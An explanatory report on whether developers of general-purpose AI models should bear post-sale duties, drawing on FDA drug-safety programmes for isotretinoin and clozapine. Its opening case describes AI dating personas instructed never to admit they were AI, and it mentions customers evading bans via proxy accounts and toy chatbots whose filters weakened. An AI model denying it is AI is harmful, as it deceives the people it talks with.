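# Post-sale duties for developers of general-purpose AI models

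## What is a post-sale duty, and what is a general-purpose AI model?

A post-sale duty is a company's obligation, after it has supplied a product, to warn buyers of a danger, watch for accidents and report them, limit who may have the product, or take it off the market. Carmakers recall cars and drug companies report side effects under such duties. Two older bodies of rules go further than most. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a drug's manufacturer to run a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme that in its strictest form allows only certified prescribers and pharmacies to supply the drug. The acne drug isotretinoin has one, and the antipsychotic clozapine had one until 2025. Extended producer responsibility (EPR) makes producers pay for or organise the handling of their products after use, mostly as waste. It is an open question whether companies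 that develop general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, should have similar continuing duties for what people do with the models after release.

In April 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, discovered that a China-based studio was running more than 20 dating apps on Claude. The apps promised human company, but about three in four profiles were AI personas instructed never to admit they were AI, and users spent in-app coins to keep writing to them. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), more than 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. No single conversation revealed the scheme. The studio's system prompt, the standing instructions a customer gives a model, read like that of an ordinary companion or role-play app. The studio deceived users through its advertising, its billing and the real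 people it hired to take video calls and ease suspicion.

Anthropic banned the accounts, told the other AI companies whose models did smaller jobs for the studio, and passed details to Apple and Google, whose app-store reviewers the studio had set out to fool. A developer in that position has further options. It could:

- warn the end users, if it can find a way to reach people it knows only as one side of a conversation;
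- report the studio to the police or a consumer regulator;
- change its automatic checks so that they look across an account's whole traffic and not at one conversation at a time;
- ask every new customer who it is and what it is building;
- refuse dating and companion apps as a class, honest ones included;
- switch the model off for everyone, which would be absurd over dating apps but less so over a graver danger.

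Developers mostly choose from that list as they see fit. A post-sale duty would turn some of those choices into obligations, as the EU has begun to do. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks in use as well as in development.

### Who supplies what to whom

In the dating case Anthropic is the developer, the company that trains a model and first makes it available. The studio is a business customer that built the model into its own product. EU law divides business customers into "downstream providers", who build an AI system on somebody else's model, and "deployers", who use an AI system in their work. The people swiping through profiles are the end users, although they did not know they were using AI. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) uses "users" for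 the organisations that procure an AI system and "subjects" for the people on whom they use it. The distinction matters because a duty to inform "users" could require telling only the studio.

Claude is a general-purpose AI model because it can do many kinds of task and other companies can build it into many products. Its developer therefore cannot list its uses in advance. Much of the literature uses "foundation model" to mean nearly the same thing. An AI system consists of a model and the interface, instructions and filters around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reviews the competing definitions and argues that a clear boundary between the two would help allocate responsibility along the supply chain. In the dating case the boundary ran between two companies, with Anthropic supplying the model and some filters, and the studio supplying everything that made the product fraudulent.

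What a developer can do about a bad customer depends mostly on how the model reached that customer. There are four ordinary routes.

- Through the developer's own app, such as ChatGPT, the developer holds the account, can see the conversations (within its privacy terms) and can change the model or close the account at once.
- Through a programming interface (API), which lets a business customer's software send text to the model and get answers back, the developer can see the traffic it retains and can cut the customer off, but it does not see the finished product or who is using it.
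- Through a cloud company that resells the model, the cloud company has the relationship with the customer, so the developer sees and polices only as much as its contract with the cloud company provides for.
- With open weights, where anyone can download the model's trained parameters and run them, the developer sees nothing and can change nothing in the copies already out.

NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes a similar spectrum, from deployment by the developer, through hosting by intermediaries, to particular business uses. Misuse also occurs on the developer's own app. Sophia (2026) reported for Reuters that, according to OpenAI, a cluster of ChatGPT accounts had run a dating scam on Indonesian men and had probably defrauded hundreds of them a month. In that case OpenAI could see the scammers writing their advertisements, whereas Anthropic, which supplied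 the studio through an API, received the chat and had to infer what the business was.

When access is resold unofficially, a developer can see every word of an exchange and still be wrong about who its customer is. The dating studio got its access through Chinese proxy services that buy or steal accounts and rotate them. Anthropic also found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi.

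"Post-sale" is a slightly odd term for a hosted model, which runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. The customer buys access, and the developer or its partner generates each answer on request. A drug company cannot change pills it has already sold, but a developer can alter a hosted model for all its existing customers. An open-weight model is more like the pills, except that the buyer can also copy it without limit. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists as a separate risk that nobody can decommission a model once its weights have been published, or stolen and leaked. Licence terms can forbid misuse, but the same paper rates them as often limited in practice at preventing it.

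### From a warning to a withdrawal

Post-sale duties run from light to heavy, roughly by how far they interfere with the customer.

1. Warn. The developer tells customers or the public about a danger it has learned of. A useful warning to toymakers, for instance, would be that safety filters can weaken as a conversation goes on. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, saw that happen in two of the seven chatbot toys it tested for its 2026 report, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).
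2. Monitor. The developer keeps looking for misuse and faults, by automatic checks on traffic or by studying samples of it.
3. Report incidents. The developer sends what it finds to a regulator or a shared register. Drug and device companies already report to the FDA in this way. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could borrow from the FDA, recommends that AI developers and the companies building on their models disclose incidents too, near misses included.
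4. Update. The developer repairs the fault, with new filters or a retrained model.
5. Restrict customers or uses. The developer verifies who is buying and sometimes why (a know-your-customer check), bars certain applications, or keeps riskier capabilities for customers who have passed further checks (tiered access). A strict REMS works at this level.
6. Withdraw. The developer stops supplying one customer, or everybody.

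The order is only rough. An unannounced update to a model that a hospital relies on for its paperwork may do more damage than a ban on a use the hospital never planned. EPR does not fit the scale well, because it is mainly a duty to pay for consequences or organise the clean-up, which a producer can do without controlling any buyer.

Withdrawing a model from a product may not end the product's sale, or even its use of the developer's models. In November 2025 PIRG reported that Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, told researchers where to find knives and matches and talked at length about sexual fetishes. OpenAI suspended the bear's maker, the Singapore company FoloToy, for breaking its policies, a spokesperson told Veltman (2025) in *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*, and FoloToy paused its sales. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after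 recall over sex chat scare* later found the bear available at the same price, with a chatbot from a platform belonging to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. FoloToy then claimed to offer GPT-5.1, though OpenAI said the company's access was still revoked. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* lists possible explanations: the claim may be false, FoloToy may have opened an account under another name, or it may be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

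The second explanation is plausible because signing up is easy. When PIRG applied for developer access at five AI companies, only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to do with the models and whether the product was for minors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Cutting off a customer has limited effect if the customer can sign up again unrecognized, so a duty to withdraw depends heavily on a duty to check who is buying.

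A post-sale duty falls between two other kinds of rule, approval before sale and compensation after harm. Approval makes a company prove something about its product, usually safety and efficacy, before anyone may buy it. Compensation lets an injured person sue, and it influences companies beforehand only through the threat of liability. A post-sale duty applies to a product already on the market, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the US regulates foundation models so little before release that the common law of torts will, for now, be the main way they are governed. Liability can also overlap with post-sale duties, as in a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a US nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The bill would treat frontier models as products under state liability law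 and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party has substantially altered the model. In deciding whether a model is defective, a court would consider, among other things, whether its control mechanisms are adequate. A developer with no way of stopping misuse would then be easier to sue, so the bill would in effect create a kind of post-sale duty.

### A product with no intended use

The FDA approves a drug for an intended use, based on evidence about the condition it is meant to treat. Doctors may prescribe the drug for something else, but its label still states the approved use. A general-purpose model has no such label. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry* reports that, according to lawyers and scholars, the agency's power over language models will largely depend on whether their intended use is to treat or diagnose a condition.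 On that reading, the same model can fall outside the FDA's authority as a homework helper and within it as a therapist.

Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), a law firm's account of an FDA advisory meeting, shows how much easier it is to regulate a product with a fixed use. The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depressive disorder. Because the patients and condition were specified, members could discuss what evidence to ask for before sale, what the label should contain and what to monitor afterwards. It is hard to imagine the same discussion about the underlying model. AI Now similarly argues that FDA methods carry over best to finished applications, and that identifying a base model's possible harms in advance may be intractable.

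If nobody can foresee a model's uses, more of the safety work has to happen once those uses exist. The Ada Lovelace Institute accordingly suggests that foundation models may need heavier monitoring after release than medical devices do. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, makes a similar argument about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own across changing settings. Its paper on the AI Act and technological neutrality (2025) finds that agents fit neither of the Act's main categories well and that much of their risk comes from choices made at deployment, and it calls for closer cooperation along the supply chain after products reach the market. But monitoring requires knowing which harms to look for. The isotretinoin programme exists to prevent one harm, damage to a fetus, and a pregnancy test is directly relevant to it. The possible harms of a general-purpose model have no such boundary,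 and *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper that sorts them for legislators, acknowledges that its categories overlap. For example, software that charges each shopper a different price can harm both privacy and household budgets.

The problem is smaller if a duty covers particular dangers rather than the whole model. Developers already name such dangers in their usage policies. Anthropic has gone further in biology. It found that automatic filters cannot reliably infer a researcher's intent from a technical question that serves medicine and weapons equally well, and concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. This restriction retrospectively defines an intended use for one part of what the model can do.

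### "An FDA for AI"

Proposals to regulate AI the way the United States regulates medicines predate ChatGPT. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, argued for this in "An FDA for Algorithms", comparing complex drugs to black-box software because people can see that both work without seeing how. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell later called for "FDA-style drug trials" for algorithms, with different levels of scrutiny, as there are for medicines and food supplements. The idea reached Congress in 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers might need a government licence to deploy the most capable models widely.

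Opponents responded quickly, with Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson warning in 2023 that licensing was a recipe for stagnation. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* renewed the argument after Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe". Its main example is beta-blockers, heart drugs whose late approval in the United States led to thousands of deaths a year, according to estimates it cites. This is a serious objection to requiring approval before sale. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to monitor or report, which keeps nothing off the market, but it has some force against restricted distribution, which also keeps a product from people it would have helped. Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large AI developers as companies instead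 of regulating models or uses.

The two most detailed comparisons with the FDA focus on approval before sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants foundation models to require approval before they reach the market, using the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices as its benchmark. AI Now does not endorse a new agency, but it considers approval the strongest point of intervention because a company that cannot sell until the regulator agrees has every reason to comply. It observes that the FDA's ability to act drops sharply once a drug is on sale. This should concern anyone who favours post-sale duties for AI developers, because hosting a model gives the developer power over its customers but does not give the regulator power over the developer.

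Both studies do make proposals for the period after release. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require developers, hosting sites and companies building on the models to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proves harmful. Anderljung and colleagues list know-your-customer checks, limits on further training by customers, bans on certain applications and strict monitoring as possible conditions for riskier models. These come close to the certified prescribers and registered patients of a drug programme. More recently, in *Check Before Launch*, the US think tank Third Way called for mandatory review, with oversight continuing after launch. However, nobody seems to have proposed a REMS or an EPR scheme for AI models by name, so comparing AI to either is an analogy without a worked-out proposal behind it.

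The closest AI proposal to extended producer responsibility (EPR) is the fund suggested in Tech Policy Press' *Building an AI Superfund*. It would make AI companies that contribute significantly to widespread harm help pay for it, as in Vermont's climate law. According to the article, Vermont's scheme is far easier to enact than to run, with years of litigation likely over whether a state may charge companies for conduct that was legal at the time. An EPR scheme would avoid that dispute by charging producers for what they put on the market from now on. But it would need some measure of the harm each model is likely to cause, and AI has no standard unit for this comparable to a tonne of packaging.

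## How do the isotretinoin and clozapine programmes control a drug after sale?

The strict drug programmes act before harm happens, whereas a climate fund like Vermont's collects money afterwards. A pharmacist may not hand over the drug until a central database confirms that the patient meets certain conditions. The main condition for isotretinoin is a recent negative pregnancy test, and for clozapine it was a blood count. The manufacturer never meets the patient, but it can enforce these conditions because the patient has to come back for the next month's supply.

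### What the FDA can require

Congress created the REMS in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which added section 505-1 to the main US drug statute. Under that section (21 U.S.C. 355-1; U.S. Code, *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, 2016), the FDA can require a programme if it determines that one is necessary to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. It must consider, among other things, how many people are likely to take the drug. The FDA can also impose a programme on a drug it approved without one if it later learns of new safety information.

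A REMS need not be heavy. Robottom and Sammarco (2024), in *Putting the Pieces Together*, an FDA training presentation, list what one may contain. It can be as little as a leaflet for patients or a plan for informing doctors, or special packaging for drugs that people might abuse. The strictest part, the "elements to assure safe use", has six possible components:

- training or certification of the people who prescribe the drug;
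- certification of the pharmacies that dispense it;
- a rule that patients may receive it only in certain healthcare settings;
- evidence of safe-use conditions, such as a test result, before a pharmacist dispenses it;
- monitoring of each patient;
- a registry of patients.

The isotretinoin and clozapine programmes used all of these except the restriction to certain settings.

The manufacturer must propose, run and assess the programme. Companies that make the same drug can share one system. Eight companies shared the clozapine programme in 2024, and the isotretinoin makers have a similar group, which hires an outside administrator to run the database and call centre. The companies therefore pay for the system, while clinics and pharmacies cover the cost of their own extra work.

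Manufacturers must also report periodically to the FDA on whether the programme is meeting its goals and whether it needs changing. Robottom and Sammarco recommend choosing one measurable indicator of success before the programme starts, much as a clinical trial fixes its primary endpoint in advance. Each year, the FDA must ask its drug-safety advisers whether the elements to assure safe use in at least one programme work and whether they are unduly burdensome, according to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, a handbook from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The advisers discussed isotretinoin in 2023 and clozapine in 2024. The FDA later loosened the isotretinoin programme and ended the clozapine programme.

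### Isotretinoin from 1982 to 2006

Isotretinoin, which Roche first sold as Accutane, treats severe nodular acne that other treatments have failed to clear, often in a single course of 15 to 20 weeks. Any dose, even taken for a short period, can also cause severe malformations of the brain, face and heart in a fetus. *Isotretinoin Background and Regulatory History* (Epps, 2023), a presentation by an FDA reviewer, cites a study of early cases that found the risk of a group of major malformations to be about 26 times the normal risk.

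Animal studies had led Roche to expect that isotretinoin would cause birth defects, so the company warned doctors against its use in pregnancy from the first day of sale in 1982. By October 1983 it had received seven reports of malformations. According to *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* (Abroms, Maibach and colleagues, 2006), Roche then put the warning in bold type, wrote to prescribers and sent pharmacists red stickers for the bottles. The FDA's chronology dates the label's boxed warning, the most prominent kind, to 1984, but Abroms and colleagues date it to 1988.

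Malformations continued, and in 1988 Roche started the Accutane Pregnancy Prevention Program. It gave doctors counselling materials and told them that, before prescribing, they should obtain signed consent and a negative pregnancy test and have the patient choose two reliable forms of birth control. The package insert described these steps as requirements, but Roche could not enforce them. In that respect they were roughly like an AI company's usage policy, which customers accept when they sign up. In 2000 the FDA's advisers learned that 36% of the women surveyed had started the drug without a pregnancy test. They recommended registering patients and prescribers and making each prescription depend on a test.

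Roche's next programme, in October 2001, did not go that far. Doctors had to put a yellow sticker on every prescription to certify that the patient had had two negative pregnancy tests, chosen two forms of contraception and signed the consent form. Pharmacists were to refuse prescriptions without one. This gave pharmacists a part in the control for the first time, but they could check only the sticker. According to the FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023), a briefing for its advisers, well over 90% of prescriptions carried a sticker, yet about 9% of the women who received a stickered prescription reported having had no pregnancy test. Meanwhile, other companies had begun to sell generic isotretinoin, each with its own safety programme.

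In February 2004 the advisers recommended a single programme for all manufacturers, with every patient, prescriber and pharmacy registered. The FDA approved that programme, iPLEDGE, in August 2005, and it became compulsory on 1 March 2006. It was the first isotretinoin programme to release the drug only to registered patients who met its conditions. In 2010 the FDA approved it as a REMS under the 2007 act, without changing its substance.

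Nearly all the women in the earlier programmes knew that they should avoid pregnancy, yet many went without the required tests or a second form of contraception. Abroms and colleagues concluded that information and unenforced requirements may not be enough. They favoured combining better information with what they called a performance-linked system, in which each step can happen only after the previous one is complete. Thalidomide and clozapine already had such systems, but far fewer people took those drugs than isotretinoin. By 2023 iPLEDGE was the largest REMS, with more than 20,000 active prescribers, more than 50,000 pharmacies and more than 300,000 new patients a year.

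### One prescription through iPLEDGE

Suppose a dermatologist wants to prescribe isotretinoin to a 22-year-old woman. The rules in force at the 2023 review required the following before she could take a capsule.

1. The dermatologist obtains certification by reading the programme's guide and signing a form that accepts its rules, and renews it every year.
2. The dermatologist counsels the patient on the risks, records whether she can become pregnant, and enrols her with a form that both of them sign. Men enrol too.
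3. She takes a first pregnancy test, begins using two forms of contraception and waits 30 days. She may commit to abstinence instead.
4. She takes a second test at least 19 days after the first. A certified laboratory has to do this one, normally in the first five days of her menstrual cycle.
5. She and the dermatologist separately enter her methods of contraception into the system. If the two entries for the main method differ, the system blocks the prescription until they correct the mismatch.
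6. She answers questions about contraception and the risk of birth defects.
7. A pharmacy, itself certified and renewed annually, asks the system for a risk management authorisation. The system checks that the prescriber is certified, that the patient is enrolled, counselled and not pregnant, that the contraception entries and questions are complete, and that the collection period is still open. It then generates a unique number. Without that number the pharmacist may not dispense.
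8. She collects the capsules within seven days of the day on which she gave the sample for her test.

The pharmacist can give her at most 30 days' supply, with no refills. A month later she needs another pregnancy test, matching pair of contraception entries, set of answers and authorisation number. She takes a pregnancy test after her last dose and again 30 days later, because the drug can endanger a fetus for about a month after treatment.

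The FDA says the 30-day limit keeps down the amount of the drug in circulation and forces everyone to complete the checks each month. In effect, the limit divides one course of treatment into about five sales, any of which the system can block. A developer that hosts its own model has similar control without such a rule, because it can refuse each request.

If the patient missed the seven-day window, the pharmacist had to cancel the authorisation and return the capsules to stock. A patient on her first prescription then had to wait until 19 days after her last pregnancy test to take another. Wenjie Sun, an FDA medical officer, explained at the meeting where Epps presented that daily urine tests in a study of women trying to conceive had detected 97% of pregnancies by 19 days after conception. A test after 19 days would therefore catch almost any pregnancy that the previous test had missed.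 On later prescriptions the patient could retest immediately, because she had already taken the drug and a delay could no longer prevent exposure.

Patients who cannot become pregnant had simpler requirements. They had to enrol, receive monthly counselling and collect the drug within 30 days of the office visit. The programme enrolled them too because a pharmacist cannot tell from a name or appearance who could become pregnant.

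Much of this procedure relies on what people report about their private lives. Matching entries show that the patient has told her doctor and the database the same thing, but she may still not use the contraception. The system also has no control over capsules left from an earlier course, or over those bought online without a prescription, which Abroms and colleagues already described as widely available in 2006. If a patient becomes pregnant, the manufacturers investigate how it happened and report to the FDA, but the patient and doctor can decline to take part.

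### Wholesalers, audits and penalties

The manufacturers' contracts also cover the supply chain, because the authorisation number would be of little use if any pharmacy could buy isotretinoin. Wholesalers agree to train their staff, keep distribution records, accept audits and ship only to certified pharmacies. Pharmacies also accept audits, and may not sell, lend or borrow isotretinoin among themselves. Pharmacies commonly borrow most other drugs from each other, and pharmacists scored poorly on a question about borrowing isotretinoin in three successive surveys.

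In 2008 the manufacturers adopted a policy on breaches that covers themselves, distributors, pharmacies and prescribers. Epps's examples of breaches include supplying the drug while unregistered, reporting a different pregnancy test result, and putting a patient in the wrong risk category. The basic sanction in a programme like this is loss of supply. A newer REMS, for the contraceptive implant Nexplanon, uses the same sanction. *HCP Action Required* (2026), from the implant's maker, Organon, told healthcare providers to complete certification by 23 August 2026 to keep their access to the product. Organon is a private company enforcing FDA-approved terms on its customers.

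Sending every prescription through one database also creates a single point of failure. In December 2021 iPLEDGE moved to a new administrator because the old one was ending its support. User records did not merge properly, many doctors, pharmacists and patients could not log in, and the call centre could not cope. Patients who had met every condition missed treatment. A month later, the FDA reported on its updates page, *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, that it had proposed two temporary solutions and that the manufacturers had called both infeasible to implement quickly. The FDA had made the programme compulsory but depended on the companies and their contractor to repair it.

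### Clozapine and the blood count

Clozapine treats schizophrenia that other drugs do not relieve. In a small share of patients it destroys neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight infection, and an ordinary infection can then be fatal. According to the Clozapine Product Manufacturers Group's *Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2024), the drug first went on sale in Switzerland and Austria in 1972, and its maker withdrew it in 1975 after 16 cases and eight deaths in Finland, though an FDA literature review counts seven deaths. Clozapine returned to the market because no other drug worked as well. Farchione's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024) summarises the trial behind its US approval in 1989, in which 30% of patients who had done poorly on at least three other antipsychotics responded to clozapine, against 4% on an older drug.

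The FDA approved clozapine with restricted distribution, under a system that the manufacturer set up in 1989 or 1990 (accounts differ). Prescribers, pharmacies and patients enrolled in a national registry. Patients had a white-cell count every week, and the pharmacy could dispense only enough tablets to last until the next count. If the count fell below 3,000 cells per cubic millimetre, the doctor interrupted treatment. If it fell below 2,000, the patient had to stop taking the drug permanently. The manufacturer kept a master list of patients with a history of severe white-cell loss, which pharmacies had to check before dispensing. The FDA later relaxed the schedule to a count every two weeks after the first six months of treatment and, from 2005, every month after the first year.

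The pregnancy test before isotretinoin treatment is meant to prevent any fetal exposure to the drug. Blood counts cannot prevent clozapine from harming the patient's white cells, but doctors can use them to detect the damage early enough to stop the drug.

Each new generic version brought its own registry, and by 2015 there were six. A patient whose pharmacy switched brands might have to enrol again. In September 2015 the FDA replaced the registries with one shared REMS, dropped the master list and let doctors continue treatment at lower counts. Pharmacists had to obtain an authorisation before each dispensing, to confirm that the prescriber was certified, that the patient was enrolled, that the latest count was no more than seven days old, and that either the count was acceptable or the prescriber had decided to continue anyway.

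The shared programme never worked that way. Problems with the website and data transfer began almost at once, and in November 2015 the FDA let pharmacies dispense without the checks. It phased some of them back in from May 2016. That August the manufacturers told the FDA that an estimated 52% of patients would not receive their clozapine if the system required a current blood count, and the FDA did not impose that requirement. The table shows which rules the FDA enforced, as Farchione and her colleagues presented them to the agency's advisers.

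| Condition for dispensing | Nov 2015 | May 2016 | Feb 2019 | Nov 2021 to Oct 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient enrolled | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| An acceptable count on file, however old, or the prescriber's reason for going ahead | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prescriber and pharmacy certified | No | No | Yes | No |
| Blood count up to date | No | No | No | No |

The programme's central rule, that each supply of clozapine required a current blood count, was therefore never in force under the shared system. From 2016, pharmacists could dispense the drug based on a count that was months old.

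The last column follows from the 2021 relaunch. The clozapine manufacturers changed administrator, as the isotretinoin makers did a month later, and replaced reports of each blood test with a monthly form. Because the old records contained duplicates and gaps, every prescriber, pharmacy and patient had to register again. When the new system opened on 15 November 2021, it had 42,943 patients, although about 112,000 had been receiving clozapine through the old one. Four days later the FDA allowed pharmacists to dispense without authorisation and wholesalers to ship to uncertified pharmacies, and it never withdrew those concessions. From 2023 the FDA estimated that 65–75% of patients were still participating, although nobody had to.

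iPLEDGE had a bad relaunch too, but its central rule survived. In the years before that relaunch, pharmacists dispensed isotretinoin without an authorisation number no more than about twice in 10,000 prescriptions. The likeliest explanation for the difference is what happens to a patient whom the system turns away. A person with acne can usually wait a few weeks. A person with schizophrenia who suddenly loses clozapine may relapse or end up in hospital, so the FDA could not afford to let the system refuse them. AI developers would face the same difficulty with a business customer, such as a hospital, that had come to depend on a model.

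### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, clozapine in effect moved from restricted distribution back to a warning. According to the FDA's *Information on Clozapine*, the agency stopped expecting anyone to take part in the clozapine programme on 24 February, and the programme formally ended on 13 June. The FDA (2025) had concluded that the label was now sufficient and that the programme could keep patients from treatment. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients no longer enrol, and pharmacists no longer check a blood count before dispensing. The boxed warning remains, patients now have a Medication Guide, and the FDA still recommends blood tests on the same schedule: weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that.

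The FDA kept the isotretinoin programme but approved a looser version on 9 February 2026.

- Prescribers may let patients take their pregnancy tests at home during and after treatment, if they have procedures to guard against misread or falsified results. Tests before treatment still have to take place in a medical setting.
- A patient who misses her first seven-day window can test again immediately, without the 19-day wait.
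- Prescribers record the counselling of patients who cannot become pregnant once, at enrolment, and no longer every month. Those patients also lose their 30-day deadline for collecting the drug.

The authorisation number and the seven-day window remain.

The FDA postponed these changes from 8 August to 15 November 2026 to allow more testing of the updated system, a reasonable precaution after the problems of 2021 (*Implementation for iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed Until November*, 2026). Until then, it would continue not to object to home tests during treatment. It had first accepted them in 2020, during the Covid-19 emergency, so the most noticeable of the new freedoms had been ordinary practice for about six years.

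The FDA has since ordered similar changes for thalidomide, lenalidomide and pomalidomide, cancer drugs that can also cause birth defects. OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) reports that patients will be able to use home pregnancy tests in some cases and that certain patient surveys will be dropped. The agency is still creating new programmes. In November 2026 it approved cemdisiran, an injection for the muscle-weakening disease myasthenia gravis. *Cemdisiran Approved as First siRNA Therapy for Myasthenia Gravis* (Halpern, 2026) reports that the drug requires enrolment in a REMS.

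## Did the drug programmes prevent harm, and at what cost?

The FDA keeps approving restricted programmes, but it has rarely been able to show how much harm they prevent. A clean test would compare similar patients with and without a programme. This isn't possible for isotretinoin or clozapine, because Roche warned against isotretinoin in pregnancy from the first day of sale, and the clozapine registry began with the drug's US launch. The available evidence is one comparison between two successive isotretinoin programmes, the programmes' own counts, and a large re-evaluation of clozapine by the FDA in 2024.

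### Isotretinoin: one comparison and several counts

*The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, 2011) compares two years of the yellow-sticker programme with two years of iPLEDGE. It covers every patient who could become pregnant and who filled an isotretinoin prescription at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, in California between March 2004 and February 2008. These 8,344 patients had 9,912 courses of treatment. The researchers confirmed 29 exposed pregnancies from patients' charts. The rate of exposed pregnancies was 3.11 per 1,000 courses before iPLEDGE and 2.67 after.

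After statistical adjustment, the hazard ratio was 0.76, meaning a patient under iPLEDGE had about a 24% lower risk of an exposed pregnancy at any given point in treatment. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 1.61, so the data are consistent with anything from a 64% reduction in risk to a 61% increase.

Shin and colleagues counted only 29 exposed pregnancies, so they could easily have missed a substantial benefit. For two groups of equal size, a common approximation puts the number of events needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at 31.4 divided by the square of the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio. By that formula, detecting a halving of the risk would take about 65 exposed pregnancies, and detecting a 24% fall would take more than 400. Shin and colleagues correctly reported no evidence of a significant decrease, but that does not show that iPLEDGE had no effect.

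The Kaiser study also compares iPLEDGE only with the sticker programme, so even a precise finding of no difference would not show how much either programme achieved beyond what a label alone would have.

The other evidence consists of pregnancy counts, and they disagree. The FDA's adverse-event database holds reports of 6,740 pregnancies during isotretinoin treatment from 1997 to 2017. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* states that more than 4,600 of the reports date from 2006 onwards, and that the yearly rate peaked at 0.65% in iPLEDGE's first year before settling between 0.3% and 0.5%. iPLEDGE's own registry recorded only 2,720 pregnancies from the programme's start to December 2021, fewer in almost 16 years than the adverse-event database gathered in 12. The FDA uses the registry to calculate a rate of about one pregnancy per 1,000 patients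 who could become pregnant and received the drug. The exact figures for the five reporting periods from 2017 to 2021 are 0.6 to 0.9 per 1,000.

Canada's programme, by contrast, is voluntary. Doctors should obtain written consent and two negative pregnancy tests and have the patient use two forms of contraception, but no database controls whether the patient gets the capsules. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*, a study of press coverage of the Canadian research, reports that the research found between 186 and 367 pregnancies among 59,271 patients in four provinces, depending on how the researchers defined a pregnancy.

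| Count | How it finds pregnancies | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| iPLEDGE registry, 2017–2021 | Reports from doctors and patients, and positive tests entered in the system | 0.6–0.9 per 1,000 patients in each reporting period |
| US adverse-event reports, after iPLEDGE's first year | Reports sent to the FDA | 3–5 per 1,000 a year |
| Kaiser in California, 2006–2008 | Researchers reading charts | 2.67 per 1,000 courses |
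| Four Canadian provinces | Researchers applying several definitions to patient data | 3.1–6.2 per 1,000 patients, or 1.8–3.6 per 1,000 courses |

Part of the gap comes from the use of different denominators. Canadian patients averaged 1.7 courses each, so the rate per course is much lower than the rate per patient. Per course, the Canadian range includes Kaiser's figure under iPLEDGE. The two populations differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but the comparison gives no sign that the American database made a dramatic difference.

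The rest of the gap comes from differences in how cases are found. Kaiser's researchers could find pregnancies that nobody had reported. The registry includes a pregnancy only if a doctor or patient reports it or a test is positive, and a patient who conceives near the end of treatment may never take another test. Adverse-event reports can include duplicates and patients outside the programme, which would raise that count. The counts also depend on how exposure is defined. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age*, a German study of data from 2004 to 2019, found 178 exposed pregnancies in its main analysis, but the number ranged from 172 to 375 under different assumptions about the daily dose and how long the drug stays in the body. The FDA's figure of one in 1,000 is therefore best read as a minimum.

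### Why the FDA judged iPLEDGE a success

iPLEDGE's first goal is "to prevent fetal exposure to isotretinoin". The FDA judged that the programme met this goal in all five periods, although 169 to 182 exposed pregnancies occurred in each. Its reasons were that prescribers and pharmacists followed the rules, tests detected 20 to 48 pregnancies before treatment in each period, and the number of reported pregnancies stayed between 182 and 189.

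The last of these is weaker than it looks. The final period covered only nine months, from March to December 2021, because the programme was about to change administrator. Its 184 pregnancies are equivalent to about 236 over a full year. Prescriptions were also growing, and pregnancies per 10,000 authorised prescriptions changed little, from 0.9 in the previous period to 1.0, so the number of exposed pregnancies probably rose.

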